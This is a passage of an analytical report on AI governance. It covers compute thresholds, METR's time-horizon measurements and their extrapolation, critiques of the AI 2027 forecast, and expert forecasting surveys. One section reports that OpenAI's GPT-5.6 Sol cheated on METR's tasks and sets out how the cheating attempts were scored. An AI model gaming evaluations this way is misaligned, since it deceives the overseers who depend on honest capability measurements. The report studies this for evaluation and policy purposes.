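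A direct test would compare dangerous-capability scores with training compute across many models, as Mertens and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro. No such study appears to exist, so the link has to be estimated in two steps, from compute to capability and from capability to danger, and each step weakens the prediction. Suppose compute explains 45 per cent of the variation in capability, capability explains half of the variation in danger, and compute affects danger only through capability. In a simple linear model, compute would then explain about 22 per cent of the variation in danger. The one-half figure is invented for illustration, because nobody has measured it.

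### Ranking models and choosing a cut-off

Compute can help rank models even if it cannot show at what level they become dangerous. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread, which gives a rough idea of how reliable a ranking would be. The table assumes that the two models come from the same developer and period, and that differences in efficiency follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Compute of the larger model | Chance that it scores higher |
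|---|---|
| 2 times the smaller model's | 63% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Compute therefore distinguishes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^23 very well, but hardly distinguishes one at 8 × 10^24 from one at 1.6 × 10^25, although the EU threshold falls between them. Comparisons between developers or across several years would be less reliable, and the table covers general knowledge, not dangerous abilities.

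Evidence that compute tracks capability does not show where to set a threshold. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted has no kink, so it gives no reason to choose 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26. Arnold and Bernardo do not consider this a serious problem, because setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is just as arbitrary. Hooker also accepts speed limits, but she thinks fixed limits suit stable quantities, and the relationship between compute and performance changes every year.

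She would instead examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the workload predictable and avoid relying on compute alone. But a percentile is no better evidence of where danger begins. Regulators would examine the same share of models whether all were harmless or half were dangerous, and in the second case most of the dangerous ones would go unexamined.

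Other proposals use capability tests to correct the compute threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let compute set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that a model trained with little compute could move into a stricter tier if it did well on dangerous-capability tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would keep compute as the main trigger but use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

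Suppose tests found a dangerous ability only in models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and regulators planned to review the threshold every two years. If efficiency grew threefold each year, they would divide that figure by 9 to cover the two years, and by another 10 to include Heim and Koessler's margin for later improvements. The threshold would then be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. With sixfold annual growth, it would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The tests would provide only the starting figure. Regulators would have to choose the margins, which lower it by a factor of 90 to 360, while estimates of efficiency growth still differ.

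## Measured capability trends and their extrapolation

Regulators who want to use capability tests to adjust a compute threshold need to know what models can do now and how fast that is changing. The best-known measure of the change comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizons of leading models have followed a fairly straight line since 2019 when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which makes them easy to extrapolate.

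### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

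METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure against a human standard. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to success against task length:

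p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time a human needs for that task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In 2025 the horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would then succeed on 36 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 2.4 hours, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

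The last figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, much like the constant chance of a radioactive atom decaying. On that assumption, the same model's 80 per cent horizon would be nearly four hours and its 99 per cent horizon about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The headline figure is therefore of little help to a regulator worried about an AI system that must almost never fail.

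The name of the measure also misleads people. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so the figure does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every such task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

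Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240 days). They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy raises every model's horizon together, which shifts the line without changing its slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, the corrected line would reach any milestone about 23 months later.

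### Revisions to the measurements

In January, METR (2026) removed or rewrote some tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat, and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31. METR also moved its tests to new software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

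This seemingly small correction compounds over time. Over two years, a horizon grows about 100-fold if it doubles every 109 days and almost 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Both analyses used the same models, so the difference came from the tasks and the testing software.

In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so a forecast for 2028 hardly changes. METR also tried other reasonable ways of fitting the data and discussed how much weight to give the estimates.

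Long tasks were a more serious problem, because a logistic curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

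In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World reported three estimates of the model's 50 per cent horizon:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

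The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Publishing all three was better practice than choosing one, because statistics cannot settle whether a model that cheated could have done the task honestly. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication, so METR did not fully control what it disclosed about the evaluation.

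The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and presented METR's tests on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited The Information in putting the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

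METR has been more open than the IIASA energy modellers, whose final report left out an unfavourable test of their own. METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, dates its changes and acknowledges its mistakes. But this openness does not make its next estimate more precise. Between January and November, METR changed the tasks, the software and the statistics, and each change made it harder to tell how much of the movement in the trend came from better models.

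### Carrying the trend forward

An extrapolation needs a starting horizon h, a doubling time d and a period T. The projected horizon is:

h × 2^(T / d)

METR's January analysis put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gave four months, or about 120 days, for METR's earlier chart. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and also shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one month of human work.

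| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Time until the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 3,500 hours | 11 months |
| 120 days | About 800 hours | 15 months |
| 196 days | About 160 hours | 24 months |

After two years, the slowest trend leads to a month of work and the fastest to almost two years of work. The data do not show which is right. Fitting only recent models assumes that something changed in 2024, while fitting the whole series assumes that recent models are above the long-term trend by chance. The result also depends on the starting point. At a 120-day doubling time, the ends of Opus 4.6's interval lead to about 340 and 4,500 hours.

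The three trends differ less in when they reach a given level than in the level they reach by a given date. All three reach a horizon of one month of work between early 2027 and early 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their slower trend from lower horizons and put the same milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Later models are an out-of-sample test of that earlier trend. Doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about five hours by February 2026, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The 2025 trend was therefore probably too slow, and Kwa and colleagues reported at the time that o3 was already above it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found after only a month that her January 2026 forecasts were much too conservative.

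The November result offers a second test. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Growth from 12 hours over that period gives 25 hours at a 196-day doubling time, 40 hours at 120 days and 62 hours at 89 days. A work week is about 40 hours, so the 120-day doubling time fits best. The test is weak, though, because METR had changed its tasks again and the uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate is larger than the differences between the three projections.

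Any of these trends could also steepen if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

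Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. The IIASA team had asked for the same kind of trust, but METR was frank about the problem. The finding is a reason to take the faster trends seriously, but a regulator can't use it to choose among them.

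### Disputes over what the tasks represent

Most critics accept that the horizon has grown exponentially on METR's tasks, but question whether those tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks are scored automatically, rarely involve scarce resources or heavy penalties for mistakes, and never require dealing with other people or AI systems. Witkin took these differences from a list in the METR paper.

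Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure the effect of realism by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that realism would lower the trend line without changing its slope. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not reveal a slower trend in work that only people can judge.

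METR's November update included work of that sort, and the results support the critics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task at one date, so they show a gap but not how quickly it is closing. Developers can train models directly on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, so there is some reason to expect slower progress in other areas.

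Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased group drawn from its researchers' peers. Who is timed does affect the results. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on real software problems from METR's own projects as the staff who maintained the code. METR accepts the point and tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since an employee who knows the project would be much quicker.

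*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far errors in human completion times could distort METR's time horizons and their doubling time. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts, although barely half of the attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who used AI to write nearly all the code, but the code is public, so others can check the result.

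The measured trend could still be too slow if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this with public data and asked METR for more.

A third complaint is that METR used too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even by accident, by training on similar problems. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors conceded that time horizons use data inefficiently and that the team had built roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

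Statisticians have also questioned the scale. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little real improvement, but would have to improve much more for the next tenfold increase, to five hours. Part of the growth in horizons as models crossed the flat stretch was therefore a product of the scale. This is less of a problem for forecasts that start from 2026, since leading models are now far beyond 30 minutes, but nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among very long tasks.

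METR's staff share many of these reservations. A METR post on the method's limits (2026) includes the view of one of the 2025 paper's main authors that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He still stood by the core results.

### Records of real research work

Data from inside AI companies now provide a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

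Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used these figures and similar ones from Google to criticise extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam estimated that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research and nine minutes in Google's with 80 per cent success. Projections based on METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

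Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths measure the time taken by outsiders with no knowledge of the project, while OpenAI's measure the time of researchers who know theirs well. If outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the project, as they did on METR's own code, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold. The remaining gap is still large and supports the claim that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do.

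Naam's argument about growth depends on the success rate he chose. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks while remaining nearly as unreliable on short ones. In METR's 2025 data, by contrast, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons had doubled at almost the same rate.

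### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose compute projections Kumar and Manning borrowed, shows how much a modeller can build on such a trend. In April 2025 Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic (one of Kwa's co-authors) published the timeline forecast behind it, which estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the programming at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

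One of the modellers' methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. Its inputs were the current horizon, its doubling time, the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, the extra time to get from benchmarks to real work, and the speed-up from AI help with research. They gave each input a range and ran many simulations. In a large share of these, the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before.

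The blogger titotal published a long critique in June 2025, and this shrinking doubling time was a main target. If the first doubling takes d months, all the later ones together with it take:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it is today. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon ten doublings above the present one, the model reaches it in 26 months. If today's horizon were 1,000 times shorter, reaching the same level would take about 20 doublings but only 35 months. Under ordinary exponential growth, the time needed would rise from 40 months to 80. METR's painstaking measurement of today's horizon therefore had surprisingly little influence on the date in these simulations.

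titotal also argued that the modellers had given too little evidence for this shape, and that their curve matched METR's past data poorly. The IIASA models had the opposite weakness, an extreme sensitivity to small changes in cost, but in both cases the structure of the model was driving its output.

The modellers replied publicly, accepted some of the errors and changed their model. They defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which is impossible under exponential growth. The argument is valid, but it supports only the general shape of the growth, not the claims that the acceleration has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right rate.

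In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its timeline model with one that predicted the full automation of coding several years later than the old model had. Early in 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Such large revisions within a year show that the forecasters respond to criticism and new data, but also that regulators should attribute little precision to any single date.

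Commentators still disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Naam finds that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, though he acknowledges that it anticipated a large gap between benchmarks and real work. The first comparison measures the pace of a company's progress and the second the reliability of its tools, so neither alone can confirm or refute the scenario.

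### Where official bodies use the trends

Government bodies cite such trends to describe the pace of change. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, produces its own version for cybersecurity, and reported in December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

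Neither document attaches a legal consequence to these figures, and the safety report makes no policy recommendations. An official who cites a trend to argue for more staff or earlier legislation needs only its general direction, which no revision has changed so far. None of the six legal instruments that use 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a threshold attaches a duty to a time horizon.

A horizon would make a poor legal trigger at present. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3, 71 or 270 hours depending on how cheating is scored, so the scoring rule would determine whether a law covering models with horizons of at least 40 hours applied to it. Developers can estimate training compute far more precisely, to within the 30 per cent that the European Commission expects.

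The EU comes closest to putting capability forecasts to legal use, through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define tiers of risk, based at least partly on capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

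This duty requires a developer to make a forecast, but the forecast does not determine when the stricter safeguards begin. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in 2028 but its model gets there in 2027, the stricter safeguards for that tier apply in 2027. The forecast is mainly for planning, since security measures and tests for a dangerous capability can take a long time to prepare.

An optimistic doubling time could still do harm by delaying that preparation. Suppose a developer sets its next tier at tasks that take one working month, and its current model has a 12-hour horizon. The developer could use the earlier table to defend an estimate of either 11 months or two years to reach the tier, depending on which of METR's models it included in the trend. Because the code requires the developer to state its assumptions, the Commission can ask why it chose the slower trend, if it did.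 The Commission can also compare the estimate with when the developer's models actually reach the tier.

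## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers draw on surveys to estimate how soon their models will reach a higher risk tier. Surveys can cover questions that have no trend to extrapolate, but they record only what people believe, so a regulator also needs to know how accurate those people have been. Some of the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament.

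### Scoring a forecast

An organiser asks each participant for the probability that something will happen by a given date, or for a range for a quantity such as a test score. In a tournament, participants may also read one another's arguments and change their answers. The organiser often takes the median of the answers, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it.

Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score each forecast. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score, a common proper rule for yes-or-no questions, is:

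(p − o)^2

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2 = (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast p equals the forecaster's belief q, so exaggerating does not help. It would help if the organiser scored people by the plain distance between p and the outcome o. Someone who believed the chance was 70 per cent would then expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

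One question in the 2022 tournament was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. Treated as a yes-or-no question, this gives:

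Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)^2 = 0.955

Experts: (0.086 − 1)^2 = 0.835

Both scores are very poor. If no system had succeeded, they would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent. A single question is not enough to show that 2.3 per cent was the wrong probability, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 times.

An average score is also hard to judge on its own. The forecasting website Metaculus defended its record on AI against the charge that it was "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. Someone who gave 54.5 per cent to the correct answer every time would get the same score. But if every event had a true probability of 30 per cent, even a forecaster who knew this would average 0.21. The fair comparison is with other forecasters on the same questions, and Metaculus found that its forecasts beat simple baselines.

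### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

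Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on the Olympiad question and three standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
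| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on progress in the same kind of model, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. These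 results modestly support count forecasts built on trends, though none of the questions the institute describes concerned compute thresholds.

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so a regulator could not have corrected the forecasts by assuming that technology always moves faster than people expect. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

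The institute also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risks deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and those views. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments suit such risks poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

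### The expert panel

The institute now asks for forecasts more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public.

In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

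In 18 days, the published record rose by 84 per cent of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months. The expert forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's older, slower trend. With a four-month doubling time, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6.5 hours by the end of December.

The May result did not prove the forecast wrong, because 3.1 hours is still less than 3.4. Scoring the final outcome may also require judgement. METR has changed its tests since the survey, so a higher figure at the end of the year may not measure quite what the panel forecast.

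In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It also cautioned that the problems change, so later models could score lower on a new set.

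According to a note beneath that post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 per cent. The institute's judgement is still reasonable, because the tournament and the time horizon question also support it. But all this evidence comes from tests and contests, and OpenAI's records suggest that progress on real work may be less even.

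The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025 and named three people who had overestimated progress on a coding test or a research test. But progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was faster than the combined forecast.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after the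 criticism.

Summaries can also mislead. In February 2026 the institute wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but an official would be wise to read the full distribution of answers before relying on a median.

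### What experts want from thresholds

Other surveys ask what governments should do. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were researchers outside it. The project involved Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

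| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
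| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The researchers used "future-proof" to mean that the thresholds should be updated often, so the experts strongly favoured revision. They disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. They were more supportive when the statement limited compute to selecting systems for closer examination, as Heim and Koessler propose. The results do not show what number of operations the experts would prefer.

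On average, respondents from companies slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents supported it (0.79). This comparison may involve very few people, because the published averages are consistent with as few as 12 respondents from companies and 33 others.

A public consultation with six open questions drew 45 participants. Of these, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted governments to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of thresholds. Only three thought compute thresholds were sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

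These answers are evidence about preferences. The view that thresholds should be enforceable is not a forecast that anyone can score, and a regulator would be misusing the survey by citing it to show that 10^25 will remain a useful threshold in 2028. The survey is also limited as a record of opinion. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are appropriate, so the survey may have implied that they are. It also predates GPT-5, which gave experts a new reason to doubt that compute tracks capability.

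### Agreement among people who share sources

The consultation also asked participants which publications they had found useful. They most often cited a paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and two co-authors (11 mentions), Heim and Koessler's paper on compute thresholds (8) and Hooker's critique (7). Partners in the project had drafted the first two, and Schuett was a co-author of the first. One participant called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities", which is close to Heim and Koessler's own wording. Participants' agreement with the papers is not an independent test of the argument, even if they read the papers critically.

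The same problem affects numerical forecasts, and a simple formula shows how much. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 166 people is about as informative as ten independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, it is as informative as two, and doubling the sample would add almost nothing. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI models above a compute threshold, but it could be high, since most forecasters would consult Epoch AI's database. A second source of data would therefore help more than another hundred respondents. Epoch AI's poll of its own staff is an extreme case of forecasters sharing a source.

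### Questions that could inform a threshold

A survey can be more useful for exposing disagreement than for producing an average. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. An average of those figures would describe neither view. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

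METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, if models achieved various hypothetical test results. A regulator could use the same design to ask which results would justify stricter legal duties. Eighteen people are too few to settle that question, but a regulator could learn from their reasons which tests are worth running.

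For a compute threshold, the European Commission could ask a panel for how many models above 10^25 FLOP it will have received notifications from developers by the start of 2028. It could score the answers against its own records rather than outsiders' estimates of compute. If the answers ranged from 50 to 500, it would also know not to plan its staffing around the median.

### How officials respond to forecasts

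Few experiments have tested whether forecasts change officials' judgement. None appears to have involved the people who set AI thresholds, or to have tested whether officials give more weight to forecasters with better records. The closest case is *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, a study by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues of 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators. Each gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, then saw climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path and gave probabilities for that path.

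About 19 per cent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards them, but on average they gave more weight to their earlier beliefs. Those who saw every model's estimate moved closer to the forecasts than those who saw only the average and a 90 per cent range. The format made no significant difference among 140 business students, who moved further towards the forecasts than the policymakers did. Some policymakers may have understood the science but doubted the emissions path or kept to their country's negotiating position. The experiment measured stated beliefs, so it cannot show whether anyone negotiated differently.

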